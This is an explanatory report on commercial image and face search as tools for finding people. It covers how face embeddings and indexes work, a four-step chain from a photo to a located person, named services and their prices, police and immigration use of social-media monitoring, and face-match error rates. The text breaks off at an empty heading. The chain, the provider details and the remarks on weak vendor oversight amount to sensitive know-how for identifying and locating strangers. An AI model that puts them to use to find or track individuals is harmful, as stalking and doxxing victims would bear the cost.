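# Commercial image search as a tool for finding people: accuracy, misuse and safeguards

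## What image search, face search and photo geolocation do

Reverse image search is web search that takes a picture instead of words. The user uploads a photograph, and the service returns copies or similar pictures, with links to the pages that carry them. Google added the feature in 2011 (Kellett, *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*, 2026), and many companies now sell versions of it. A face search engine is narrower and returns web pages showing faces similar to the one in the uploaded picture. Photo geolocation uses what a picture shows, such as a skyline or a road sign, to estimate where it was taken.

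Most people use these tools for ordinary purposes, such as looking up a lamp they saw in a café or checking whether a war photograph is really ten years old. But people can also look up a person in a photograph, and someone who wants to harass a stranger can buy the same search as a photographer looking for stolen work. How much the search would help a harasser depends first on what the software does with the picture.

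### How a picture becomes searchable

Search services compute an embedding for each image, a list of often hundreds of numbers that a neural network produces from the picture. They compare embeddings because two photographs of the same woman taken years apart share almost no pixels, so comparing the files directly would not match them. Engineers train the network to give similar images similar embeddings, and the training determines what counts as similar. A network trained on faces produces nearly the same numbers for the woman at twenty-five and at thirty, while one trained on scenes does so for two pictures of a harbour, even if different people appear in them.

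The embedding of a face is also called a face template. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on attacks against face recognition, explains that modern systems use a network to map the whole face to an embedding, then compare faces by the distance between their embeddings. Face search companies and journalists often simplify this by describing templates as measurements of the gaps between eyes, nose and mouth. Because the system compares embeddings, adding a new person requires only storing one more, without retraining the network, so a company can add strangers by the million as its software crawls the web.

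The software compares the embedding of the uploaded picture (the probe), q, with the embeddings in the stored collection (the gallery), x₁ to x_N, and looks for the entry i with the smallest distance ‖q − xᵢ‖. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the open-source search software that Meta maintains, describes two forms of this search. One returns the k nearest entries, and the other returns every entry within a fixed distance ε. The difference matters for face search because some k faces are always the nearest, so the first form returns somebody even when the person is absent from the gallery. The second can return an empty list, but a smaller ε misses more true matches and a larger one produces more false alarms.

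Checking every entry is too slow at web scale. With ten billion faces stored as 500 numbers each, a single search would take about five trillion multiplications. An index avoids most of that work, at a small risk of missing the best match. One common design, which *NLP-Powered Repository and Search Engine for Academic Papers* (2024) explains for a search engine over research papers, sorts the embeddings into clusters in advance and stores the centre of each. The software compares the probe with the centres, picks the closest few clusters, and measures distances only within those, using compressed copies of the embeddings. If the ten billion faces fall into 100,000 equal clusters and a search opens 100 of them, it examines ten million faces, a thousandth of the collection.

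A graph index instead links every embedding to some of its neighbours and to a few distant entries. The search follows these links towards the probe, keeping a shortlist of the closest entries so far. In *A Power Law in Logarithm's Clothing*, Maghrebi, Eslami and Dayan (2026) measured how the work grows with the collection when the index must keep finding 90 to 99% of the true nearest neighbours. On all eight of their datasets it grew as N^c, where N is the size of the collection and c is between 0 and 1. On the two datasets that became large enough relative to their complexity, growth began to slow further. If c were one half, a collection ten times as large would take about three times the work. None of the datasets held face templates, so the exponent for a face gallery is a guess. Still, the size of a ten-billion-picture collection does little by itself to keep a person from being found.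 Accuracy falls as the collection grows if the search effort is fixed, but the operator can recover it with more computing.

A face search can therefore fail in two ways. The network may place two photographs of the same man far apart, or the index may skip the cluster that contains the matching photograph. More computation fixes only the second problem.

### Four searches on one snapshot

Suppose someone posts a holiday photo of a friend on a travel blog. The friend, a woman with a striped bag, is eating ice cream on a harbour wall, and a man she has never met is walking past behind her. Four kinds of search would treat the photo differently.

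| Search | What has to match | What it would return |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | The same picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured | The friend's blog, and any page that reused the photograph |
| Similar pictures | General look and content | Other harbours, other people eating ice cream, shops that sell the bag |
| Same face | The face template | The woman at a company event or in a running club's gallery, plus some lookalikes |
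| Same place | Buildings, shoreline, signs | Other visitors' pictures of that harbour, and with them the name of the town |

Copy search is the oldest and most limited of these. TinEye, a Canadian service, reduces the picture to a "fingerprint" and compares it with the fingerprints in its index. It can find edited versions of the picture, but the company says it cannot find different images of the same person. If the friend had never posted the snapshot, a copy search would find nothing.

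General image search returns copies of a picture mixed with similar pictures, and it can now search for several objects in a scene separately. McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *Ask a Techspert*, describes how a Google model identifies the objects in a photograph and searches for all of them at once, so a bag and a harbour in the same picture would each get their own results. GIJN's *Facial Recognition Made Easy*, a guide for investigative journalists, says conventional search engines are poorly equipped to identify faces because they have to weigh image search against privacy, and it recommends dedicated tools. Lenso.ai's *AI Reverse Image Search* page describes a service that combines these functions. One upload leads to separate results for people, duplicates, places, and similar or related pictures, though the company offers face search only in selected regions.

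Of the three tools, only face search can start from an unpublished photo of a person and find a different photo of them from years earlier. It also works on people in the background who never agreed to be in the photo. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), notes that a screenshot or a fleeting photo is enough to start a search on PimEyes, the best-known face search engine.

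The other searches can also reveal who or where people are. *The Indicator Guide to building your own reverse image search engine* (Jhaveri, 2026) describes matching users of the chat service Discord to accounts on the games platform Steam by their profile pictures, and comparing features inside buildings with pictures from housing catalogues. Matching profile pictures is a form of re-identification, which links an unnamed person's picture to other pictures or records of the same person, and it can work even when the picture is a cartoon rather than a face. Comparing building features is place search, which doesn't need a person in the picture.

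### The chain from a photo to a located person

None of the open face search engines returns a home address. Bellingcat's *FaceCheck.ID* page, part of the investigative group's guide to research tools, points out that the service supplies no full name or email address, and that the user has to work through the linked pages for clues such as usernames and possible locations. Getting from a photograph of a stranger to a place where that stranger will be is therefore a chain with four links:

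1. The person is in the index: the gallery holds at least one other picture of them.
2. The search returns that picture, and the user recognises it as the right person.
3. The page around the picture gives a name, or an account that leads to one.
4. The name, or the scene in a picture, gives a place, such as a workplace or a street.

The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances of its links, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones have held:

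P(located) = P(indexed) × P(matched | indexed) × P(named | matched) × P(placed | named)

The vertical bar means "given". With invented figures of 80%, 80%, 50% and 50%, the product is 16%. Although each step has at least an even chance of succeeding, a searcher looking for one particular stranger would fail about five times in six. A searcher who had photographs of a hundred strangers and would accept any of them as a victim would expect to locate sixteen.

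Estimates of how many people a search can name will be wrong if they treat having a photograph in the index and having a name on some page as independent. Suppose half the residents of a town have a staff page with their photograph and name, and the other half have nothing online. Multiplying the two shares gives a quarter, but a perfect search could name half the residents, because the people with indexed photographs are the same people whose names are online. The things that make a person findable tend to occur together, and an average hides how exposed some people are.

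The formula also covers only one route. If a snapshot went online within the hour and shows a recognisable harbour, a searcher can work out the location without a name. A former partner already knows the name and can start at the fourth link. Such shortcuts can only raise the overall chance of finding the person. The formula also counts only correct outcomes, but a false match at the second link can lead through a real page to the address of the wrong person.

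### Stalking, doxxing and tracking

The three harms need different parts of the chain.

Doxxing is publishing someone's identity or private details without consent, exposing them to harm. The word comes from 1990s hackers, who punished opponents by "dropping dox" (documents) on them. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification by the scholar Douglas that fits the chain fairly well, though all three types also require someone to publish the information. Deanonymizing doxxing ties a pseudonymous identity to a real person, which requires following the chain as far as the name. Targeting doxxing reveals contact details or a location, and usually needs the fourth link. Delegitimizing doxxing exposes intimate or reputation-damaging material, and a match may be the only link needed if the matched picture is itself damaging.

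Image search is only one source of such details. Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had experienced doxxing in mainland China. Most of the doxxers the interviewees described were ordinary users, including classmates, former partners and strangers from comment sections. Addresses and identity numbers tended to come from people with access to leaked or grey-market data.

Stalking is repeated unwanted pursuit or contact that causes fear or distress, and it requires a way to reach the person. Online stalking needs only an account that accepts messages, so the chain can stop at the third link or just before it. Following someone home requires the fourth. The first two links matter most when the stalker is a stranger with a photograph, and they matter to an acquaintance mainly if the victim has moved or changed names.

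Tracking means following one person's whereabouts or activity over time, and it doesn't require a name. GIJN describes journalists using video software to follow people through footage of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, with no names on the screen. Tracking does require the fourth link repeatedly, with dates. Web pictures are poorly suited to this because most show where someone was last month or some years ago. Alerts help a little. PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* page offers notifications when new matches for a face appear online, 10 on the cheapest plan and 500 on the most expensive. The company markets them for monitoring one's own face.

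### Who sells these searches

The providers fall into groups that differ mostly in who they accept as customers. Brand-monitoring suites sell visual listening, the automatic scanning of social media pictures for logos, products and scenes, to marketing departments that want to know where their companies' goods appear. The software is designed to detect the logo on a bag, but the pictures it finds can also show the person carrying it.

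General image search is free and widely used. Google Lens, which searches from a phone camera or screen, handled more than 20 billion searches a month by February 2025, according to *Use Lens to search your screen while you browse on iOS* (Blair and Sexton, 2025). Lens has more than 1.5 billion monthly users, according to a later interview by Google's La Prairie.

Open face search engines sell searches to anyone. Two programmers in Poland founded PimEyes in 2017 (Michigan Public, 2023), and it now belongs to a Georgian businessman. The company advertises more than 10 billion images and results in under five seconds. In Germany the basic plan costs €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day, according to Köver, and the top plan has no daily limit. The company's figures deserve some caution, because the same web page gives its accuracy as 99.5% in one place and 98% in another. Bellingcat's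 *PimEyes* page cites the chief executive's figure of at most 2.1 billion faces in 2022, but one image can hold many faces or none, so comparing that figure with the 10 billion images does not show how fast the index has grown. PimEyes says it searches only public websites and leaves out social media, though journalists at netzpolitik.org found social media photographs in its results in 2020.

FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* page lists social media among its sources, along with news sites, mugshots, sex-offender registers and videos. The service scores each result from 50 to 100 and labels scores of 90 or more a "Certain Match", though the same page warns that many unrelated people look alike. Customers buy credits in cryptocurrency, starting at $6 for 12 searches, according to ToolJunction's *About FaceCheck ID*. It is unclear how many faces the service covers. Biometric Update's *Facial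 recognition search engine claims 50K new photos of missing people* gives 920,000 "faces", while the software directory Aicovery's *FaceCheck ID* entry gives 793 million. The smaller number seems too low for a service that searches social media.

Lenso.ai claims to have billions of images. Its subscriptions start at about $20 a month, and customers can open 50, 500 or 5,000 source links a month, depending on the plan (*Pricing*). These three services are the best known of a larger group. For *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*, Silverman (2025) sent a questionnaire to nine such services. Three filled it in and a fourth replied by email. Some would not say who owned them.

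Clearview AI, an American company, sells face search to police and other government agencies. 404 Media's *Here Is NASA's Contract with Clearview AI* describes it as the first company to let outside customers search for a face and link it to that person's online activity, such as social media profiles. Its collection of facial images is several times the size PimEyes advertises. A September 2025 contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement described more than 50 billion images, and a contract with US Customs and Border Protection, which FedScoop reported, described more than 60 billion. The Arkansas State Police agreed to pay $40,370 for three years, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Arkansas State Police* entry. The immigration agency's contract was worth $9.2 million, and its stated purposes, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project records them, include "identifying,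 locating, and apprehending suspects".

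## From monitoring brands to monitoring people

Unlike Clearview AI, which designed its software to identify people, brand-monitoring companies designed theirs to find logos, and most of their customers want little else. But police forces and immigration officers have also bought tools that draw on the same public posts, in some cases the same tools that marketers use. How easily someone could use such a tool to follow an individual depends on which of its parts would have to change.

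### How visual listening works

Visual listening begins with collecting posts. Many social media platforms offer an application programming interface (API) through which approved software can request posts in bulk. A monitoring company can use the API, buy the data from a partner, or scrape public pages, which means running a program that loads and copies them. Platforms' terms commonly forbid scraping.

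Software then inspects the pictures. *Social Listening 3.0*, a blog post by API4AI, which sells image recognition, describes a filter that removes irrelevant or indecent images, followed by detectors for logos, product shapes and packaging. These can pick up cues as slight as a bottle's silhouette. The software gives each detection a confidence score and passes on only those with high scores. Other detectors recognise the setting, and optical character recognition reads any words in the picture.

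Marketers pay for this because many customers photograph a product without naming it. Talkwalker, which sells monitoring software, claimed in *Introducing Image Recognition* (2016), the announcement of its logo detector, that up to 80% of pictures showing brands don't mention them in the accompanying text. It did not say whose research that was.

The software stores each detection with the post's author, time and, if the user tagged a place, location. It can also send an alert when something new or unusual appears. Talkwalker advertised that companies could follow pictures of their brand in real time. Even this ordinary commercial product could be used to identify individuals, since Talkwalker also advertised that a legal department could see who had posted an altered logo and ask that person to take it down.

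Privacy campaigners objected early. The Drum's *Advertisers harnessing image recognition tech to scan social media images* describes software from a company called Ditto Labs that found logos in public photographs, recognised whether the occasion was a picnic or a party, and used location data to tell where the picture was taken. Ditto's chief executive called it a market research tool that could show a football club which other brands its fans wear. Emma Carr of the campaign group Big Brother Watch thought companies should ask for explicit permission first.

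### BrandImageNet, step by step

Liu, Dzyabura and Mizik (2019) went beyond detecting logos in *Visual Listening In*. They trained a model, BrandImageNet, to estimate whether a photograph looks glamorous, rugged, healthy or fun, so that a company could see how its customers portray its brand.

They collected labelled examples from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For each of the four words and their opposites (drab, gentle, unhealthy and dull), they took about 2,000 of the top search results, for a total of 16,368 photographs. A picture that came up for "rugged" counted as a positive example of ruggedness, and pictures from the other searches counted as negative ones.

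So small a set would not train a large network from nothing. The researchers started with a network that others had trained on 1.2 million photographs to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart, and replaced its last layer with four outputs, one per word. A sigmoid function turns each output into a separate probability between 0 and 1, so one picture can score high on both rugged and fun. Training then adjusted the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

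L = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₐ [yₙₐ log pₙₐ + (1 − yₙₐ) log(1 − pₙₐ)]

N is the number of training photographs, yₙₐ is 1 if photograph n carries label a and 0 if it doesn't, and pₙₐ is the model's probability for that label. The penalty grows steeply as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The researchers let the new layer change ten times as fast as the old ones so that the network kept most of what it had learned about objects.

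On photographs held back from training, the model was right about 90% of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right about 88% of the time, because only about 2,000 of the 16,368 pictures were positive examples of any given word. The other reported measure is more informative. Given one random positive and one random negative picture, the model gave the positive one the higher probability about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

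They then turned to Instagram. Through its API they collected photographs that users had tagged with the names of 56 clothing and drinks brands, removed spam, resale posts and the brands' own posts, and kept 114,367, or about 2,000 per brand. The score for brand b on attribute a is the average probability over that brand's N_b photographs:

score(b, a) = (1/N_b) Σₙ pₙₐ

Prada scored 0.24 for glamorous and 0.07 for rugged, while the outdoor brand Eddie Bauer scored 0.18 and 0.17. Scores for several attributes correlated with consumers' survey responses about the same brands, though the correlation with a national survey was weak for some, such as how healthy a clothing brand seems.

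Averaging matters a great deal here because the model is unreliable on pictures where it is uncertain. When the researchers asked people to judge 600 of the Instagram pictures, the model agreed with the majority on 82.5%, about as often as a single judge did. But they had chosen two-thirds of the pictures because the model was nearly certain, half of them that the attribute was present and half that it was absent. On the remaining third, where its probability was near one half, it matched the majority only 52 to 58% of the time, depending on the attribute. An average over 2,000 photographs can still be precise despite many such mistakes. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the average would have a standard error of 0.3/√2000, or about 0.007, and the gap of 0.06 between Prada and Eddie Bauer would stand out clearly.

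The average also leaves out the people who took the photographs, but they are still in the data. For 81.5% of the consumers' Prada photographs, at least one of three reviewers judged that the image showed a personal experience with the product. The researchers could remove the brands' own posts only because they knew which account each post came from.

### What carries over to a person

Following a person would use most of the same parts.

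| Component | Monitoring a brand | Following a person | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Posts with a hashtag or logo | Posts from an account or a place | The query |
| Author data | Who the customers or infringers are | Whose post it is | Nothing |
| Time and geotag | Where the product appears | Where the author was | Nothing |
| Logo, scene and text detection | Packaging, shops, slogans | Uniforms, emblems, signs | The list of targets |
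| Alerts | A burst of complaints | One person's new post | The query |
| Averaging | Produces the result | Hides the person | Drops out |
| Face templates | Unnecessary | Find the person in other people's pictures | Must be added |
| Links between accounts | Mostly unnecessary | Connect a pseudonym to a name | Must be added |

Monitoring people does not always require the two additions, face templates and links between accounts. Someone who posts under their own name and tags their location has already supplied the third and fourth links in the chain from a photo to a located person, so the watcher needs no face search. The watcher needs face templates when the target doesn't post or when the search starts with a photograph of a stranger, and links between accounts when the target uses a pseudonym or keeps separate identities on different platforms.

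Errors also matter more when monitoring people. One doubtful photograph does no harm to a brand's average, but an alert that a particular man was at a particular bar depends entirely on a single detection. Account names are much safer in this respect because software compares them exactly and doesn't have to estimate a match.

### Geofeedia

The first well-documented shift from monitoring brands to monitoring people involved data feeds more than software. Geofeedia, a Chicago company, sold software that let clients monitor posts tied to a chosen location. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California sent public records requests to 63 law enforcement agencies in the state and found emails in which Geofeedia promoted its access to three platforms. Cagle, a lawyer for the organisation, described what each had supplied. Instagram provided a stream of public posts, including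 any location data that users had attached. Facebook provided a feed of public posts on a chosen topic, such as a hashtag, event or place, which it had intended for media companies and brands. Twitter, through a subsidiary, provided a searchable database of public tweets.

Marketers were using the same sources. Liu and colleagues collected their Instagram photographs between May and October 2016, and Instagram ended Geofeedia's access on 19 September that year, so for some months marketing researchers and a police supplier were both using Instagram's API. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Facebook, Twitter and Instagram helped police track minorities in Ferguson and Baltimore* (2016), buyers of Twitter's full stream of tweets included retailers looking for product mentions, financial firms, the Red Cross and law enforcement. Geofeedia did not get that full stream.

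Geofeedia claimed 500 law enforcement and public safety clients. Denver's police spent $30,000 on the software, according to Motherboard's *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Block Geofeedia*. Police in Oakland and Baltimore used it to monitor protests, and the company boasted to other forces about its coverage of the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed a teenager there. The most specific account of the tool leading police to particular people comes from one of the company's own case studies, reported in Fortune's *Police Used Facebook, Twitter Data to Track Protesters* (2016). In it, a Baltimore detective sergeant described officers intercepting children with backpacks full of rocks after Geofeedia's staff alerted them to chatter from a local high school. Marketing is weak evidence of how well a product works, but the case study does show what the company wanted police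 to buy it for.

The company's chief executive, Phil Harris, told the news agency AFP that responders had used the software after the Boston Marathon bombing and during Hurricane Matthew, and that the company's policies kept users from inappropriately identifying people by race, religion or political belief (*Firm linked to social media surveillance loses data access*, 2016). Facebook stressed that the company had seen only what users had chosen to make public.

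### Crimson Hexagon

Crimson Hexagon, a Boston analytics firm, is closer to a pure brand-monitoring company. Its clients included Adidas, General Mills and the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev. In July 2018 the Wall Street Journal asked Facebook about the firm's contracts with US government agencies and a Russian nonprofit with ties to the Kremlin. Facebook suspended the firm while it investigated. It also admitted it had no information about its developers' private contracts, according to Fortune's *Facebook Suspends App Tied to Researcher Running Election Study* (2018).

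The firm's chief technology officer, Chris Bingham, replied that it collected only public posts, and that government clients, like its other clients, wanted a "broad-based and aggregate understanding" of public opinion (WBUR's *Facebook Suspends Boston Analytics Firm Crimson Hexagon* (2018)). That reasonably describes most such customers. A ministry that wants to know how people feel about a policy needs a score like Prada's, and has no use for the names of the people whose posts produced it. But Bingham did not address what the platform would have let customers do.

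Facebook restored the firm's access in mid-August, less than four weeks after the suspension. The firm said the inquiry had found that it had not used Facebook data for government surveillance (CNN (2018)). Facebook confirmed the reinstatement and thanked the firm for its cooperation, but published no findings.

The firm's blog post shows that it could have known little about its customers' conduct. Government clients made up less than 5% of its business, and it had vetted them much as it vetted others, to understand what they planned to do "in order to make them successful", as its chief financial officer put it (quoted by BGR). It said that, to its knowledge, none had used the platform to watch any individual or group, and it promised ongoing monitoring of government customers without saying how (VentureBeat's *Analytics firm Crimson Hexagon regains Facebook access following scrutiny over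 government contracts*). The case documents a suspicion and an inquiry, but nobody has shown publicly that a client used the platform to follow a person.

### Zignal Labs, Tangles and US immigration enforcement

Zignal Labs began in media monitoring and now describes its business as intelligence for national security. In September 2025, procurement records showed that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had bought licences for Zignal's platform through a reseller, Carahsoft, in a five-year contract worth $5.7 million (Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media*). The licences went to Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative arm, according to Neowin's *ICE now using AI software...*.

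The figure of eight billion posts a day comes from Zignal Labs' own pamphlet. The company's website claims more than eight billion "data points" a day from more than 50 million sources, but the data points may not all be posts. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flagged one item in a million would raise 8,000 false alerts a day that somebody would have to read.

The platform uses computer vision and optical character recognition, the same techniques that find a logo on a shopping bag. According to a passage from The Verge quoted in beSpacific's *ICE is building a social media panopticon*, the company's pamphlet also promotes its ability to capture geolocated images and videos and to alert operators. A report reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *United States* (2025) claims that the system can also identify people from patches and emblems in photographs. A patch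 can show which unit or club someone belongs to, but identifying them by name takes more information. The same report calls the alerts automated target lists for deportation. The procurement records show what ICE bought, but not that it located anyone with it.

Another ICE contract borrowed even more from brand management. In May 2025 the agency drafted a work statement for real-time monitoring of "all social media activities" on nine platforms, including Instagram, Flickr and Pinterest. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) describes the terms, under which contractors were to flag negative references to the agency every day, score each post about it by how favourable it was, and follow individual users for weeks or months, noting their moods, their subjects and how often they posted. A company might order the first two services for its own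 brand, but the third monitors the people who complained.

Amivero, a Virginia company, won the order in September 2025, worth up to about $8.2 million over three years. Contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff on the work. The Wall Street Journal, cited by YAC News, reported that contractors for the ICE office running the order compile dossiers on people they flag, with names, workplaces, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and vehicle registrations where they can find them. Social Security numbers rarely appear in posts, so once someone is flagged, staff presumably get much of this information from other records.

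The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, denies conducting mass surveillance. It says it uses technology to investigate crime and points to a steep rise in threats against officers, but when asked, it withheld the annual count behind its percentage for death threats. According to ICE's privacy assessment, all the tools run searches built on threat-based keywords. That is hard to reconcile with a work statement in which the agency requested daily summaries of criticism, although what contractors do may differ from what it requested. The monitoring has already led to a lawsuit on free speech grounds, as Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*.

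The Intercept found that one of ICE's solicitations for this kind of monitoring also requested face recognition, which brand software lacks. The system had to be able to use a photograph of a subject to search the internet for everything connected with that person.

Tangles, from the company Penlink, combines social media monitoring with face matching. ICE bought it in September 2025 together with Webloc, a tool for querying the movements of mobile phones, for $2 million. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of reporting by 404 Media, Tangles detects faces in an image and attempts to identify them, analyses the sentiment of a target's posts, and lets users put social media accounts on a watch list. Marketers also use sentiment analysis, but a brand suite starts from a logo and collects information about people incidentally, whereas Tangles starts from a target. Someone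 misusing Tangles would have face matching and a watch list in one product, while someone misusing a brand suite would have to find face matching elsewhere.

### Cutting off the data

Platforms have strong control over companies that depend on their APIs because they can cut off access. Both Geofeedia and Crimson Hexagon lost access within weeks or months of a complaint. But the platforms' own checks didn't uncover the problem in either case. The ACLU got Geofeedia's emails by requesting them from police forces, and Facebook learned of Crimson Hexagon's government contracts from a newspaper's questions.

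Written rules against surveillance had limited effect. Of Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, only Twitter had a public policy in 2016 that specifically banned using its data for surveillance. It added further contract terms for Geofeedia that February. In July Geofeedia was still promoting its product as a way to monitor protests, and Twitter sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Twitter did not suspend its access until 11 October, the day the ACLU published its findings. Facebook and Instagram, which had no such policy, had cut Geofeedia off three weeks earlier, after the ACLU told them what it had found. Cagle and his colleagues asked all three platforms for human and technical audits of developers and their customers, which would have addressed the weak enforcement.

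Cutting off API access also affects only companies that need the platform's permission. A firm that scrapes public pages, or buys data from someone who does, can continue without an API account. To stop such a firm, the platform would have to detect and block the scraping, or sue.

### Clauses against surveillance

Monitoring companies pass the platforms' rules on to their customers, usually with some of their own. Talkwalker's *Content Limitations* (2021), in force from 7 January 2021, has a clause headed "No surveillance of data subjects". It bars customers from using the service to profile people by religion, politics, health and similar traits, or to isolate an individual "for disciplinary, discriminatory, or unlawful purposes". It also bars them from conducting surveillance or investigations of any person, group or event to gather intelligence for policing, espionage or the protection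 of private rights. The ban on investigations to protect private rights is in tension with the company's 2016 advertisement, which recommended image recognition to legal departments looking for people who misuse a logo.

The equivalent from Brandwatch (2026), another large monitoring company, dates from 11 February 2026. Customers may not use its data with the intention of causing harm, build a historical database from it, or run background checks. They also may not use the services "to perform facial recognition", the component a brand suite lacks, though this ban applies "subject to applicable law". Customers may not isolate a single individual for unlawful or discriminatory purposes.

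Talkwalker's and Brandwatch's terms both forbid stalking clearly enough, since it is unlawful in many places. They are less clear about a company that studies one persistent critic's posts for months without breaking any law. Talkwalker's terms would forbid this if the company meant to discipline the critic or gather intelligence to protect its private rights. Brandwatch's would forbid it mainly if the company intended harm or profiled the critic by politics, religion or another sensitive trait. Both require the provider's consent before a customer passes data to a public agency, but Talkwalker's also rule out use for policing and intelligence work.

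Checking is the weaker part of both documents. Talkwalker subjects customers to an "on-going compliance review", may suspend or terminate the service immediately, and will share a customer's identity and usage with a platform that requires it. These are real powers, but the text does not show how often they are used. Brandwatch's appendix makes customers responsible for complying with the terms of X, Meta, Reddit and others. If a platform requires advance approval for a use, the customer must wait for it in writing. Brandwatch itself approves uses of its API and reserves the right to validate what customers do with data they obtain through it. The appendix gives Brandwatch no similar right over customers who simply log in and search.

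The publicly known enforcement consists of platforms acting against vendors. The reporting on Geofeedia, Crimson Hexagon and Zignal describes no case of a vendor suspending a customer for watching a person. In the closest case, Crimson Hexagon declined to sign a contract with an agency after Twitter raised concerns about how the data would be used, as the Wall Street Journal reported and VentureBeat repeated. These clauses may do the most good before a sale, when a platform's objection can lead the vendor to turn down the customer.

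### Private stalkers

There is no private stalker in any of these cases. The users were police forces, government agencies and contractors working for them.

Easier alternatives probably explain most of this. A former partner who knows someone's account can read its public posts for free. A stranger with only a photograph needs face search, which brand suites don't provide. An open face search engine sells it for a few dollars. Neither would gain much from software that can scan for the logos of 30,000 brands.

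Price is also a barrier for individuals, though the public prices are all for government buyers. Denver's $30,000 and the Zignal contract's average of $1.1 million a year are far more than most individuals would spend, and far above the price of a basic PimEyes subscription. Vetting probably adds a small further barrier. A private person would need to pass for a business customer, and Brandwatch requires each login to belong to one named individual at the customer's company or working for it. But Crimson Hexagon's account of its own vetting suggests that sales teams ask what customers want mainly to sell them the right product.

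None of these barriers applies to a marketing agency employee who already has a login. The employer has paid, the vendor has approved the account, and searching for a former girlfriend's posts looks much like searching for a customer's. Such misuse would also be very hard to discover from outside. The ACLU could demand records from police forces and journalists could read ICE's contracts because these are public bodies, but marketing agencies aren't subject to records requests. The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence that outsiders don't buy these suites to stalk people, but it doesn't show much about insiders. Individual logins would let an employer or vendor trace a search to the person who ran it, if someone kept the logs and checked them.

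## How accurately a face search identifies a stranger

Face search is the most relevant kind of commercial image search for someone who has only a photograph of a stranger. Companies market it as nearly perfect, and PimEyes advertises an accuracy of 99.5%. But a search can either return the wrong person or miss the right one, so a single accuracy figure is of little use. Researchers have also measured most error rates on photographs much cleaner than those on the web.

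### Misses and false alarms

The best-known tests of face recognition come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines two error rates for one-to-many search, in which software compares one image of a face with a whole gallery. The miss rate is how often a search fails to return the right person when that person is in the gallery. The false alarm rate is how often a search returns somebody when the person sought is not in the gallery.

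A face search produces fewer false alarms but more misses when the software requires a stricter match. Operators usually set the strictness as a threshold on a similarity score, which is high when two embeddings are close together. Suppose two photographs of the same woman score 0.62, because she is wearing sunglasses in one of them, while photographs of two unrelated men who look alike score 0.65. A threshold of 0.6 accepts both pairs and one of 0.7 rejects both, and no threshold accepts only the woman's pair, because the men's pair scores higher.

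Some operators use no threshold. A police system may return the eight closest faces whatever their scores and leave the choice to a detective, which makes the false alarm rate 100%. Consumer services are similar. FaceCheck.ID, for example, also shows low-scoring results and lets the customer decide which to believe. The scores are a weak guide, because NIST warns against reading them as probabilities, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person.

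People are also unreliable at comparing faces they don't know. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a 2024 NIST slide deck by Grother, Ngan and Watson, summarises a study of forensic face examiners and "super-recognisers", people who are unusually good at recognising faces. Some made no mistakes, but accuracy varied widely within every group. A former partner looking through search results has a much easier task because the face is familiar.

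### A gallery of three billion

Errors that are negligible when software compares two photographs become important when it compares one photograph with billions. Let the false match rate, FMR, be the chance that pictures of two different people score above the threshold. For a gallery of N pictures, a search for someone who is absent from it will produce on average

expected false matches = N × FMR

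NIST gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, using software with a false match rate of one in a million. The expected number of false matches is 0.0005 per visitor, so with 10,000 visitors a day the staff would have about five false alarms to check. At the same threshold, the software would produce about 3,000 false matches in a single search of three billion pictures.

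If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. For three billion pictures this gives:

| False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 3,000 | Practically 100% |
| One in a billion | 3 | 95% |
| One in ten billion | 0.3 | 26% |
| One in a trillion | 0.003 | 0.3% |

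PimEyes advertises more than three times as many pictures, which would raise the expected numbers in proportion.

Independence here means that a false match with one entry doesn't change the chance of a false match with the next. Lookalikes break this assumption. A man with a common face may match dozens of strangers, while a man with an unusual face matches nobody. If one lookalike has forty photographs online, the software will probably match most of them or none. An average of three false matches per search could therefore consist of many searches with none and a few with thirty or forty. The average would still be three without independence, provided the FMR is right for the people in the gallery, but the chance of at least one false match would be lower than 95%.

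A face search can confuse relatives who look alike. Grother and colleagues describe using a photograph of a presenter's sister to search a gallery of 12 million mugshots that included the presenter's picture. Ten algorithms ranked the presenter first. Their match scores were weak, so a strict threshold might have removed the match, but a service that shows its best candidates whatever their scores would have put the wrong sister at the top.

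The formula also assumes that the software compares the probe with every entry separately, but some developers adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery, and others use an index like those that web-scale services need. NIST found that the false alarm rate for some of these algorithms stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, so a well-designed service could do better than the figures in the table.

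Searching billions of images requires a far lower false match rate than laboratories usually measure. In NIST's demographic tests, the threshold corresponds to about one false match in 16 million comparisons between women born in Eastern Europe. A search that made three billion such comparisons would produce about 190 false matches. To bring the false alarm rate for searches of that size down to 1%, an operator would need a false match rate of roughly one in 300 billion. At a NIST conference in 2025, the face recognition vendor ROC urged testers to start measuring at rates of one in 10 million and one in 100 million, and warned that even this would require a great deal of data.

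### NIST's results

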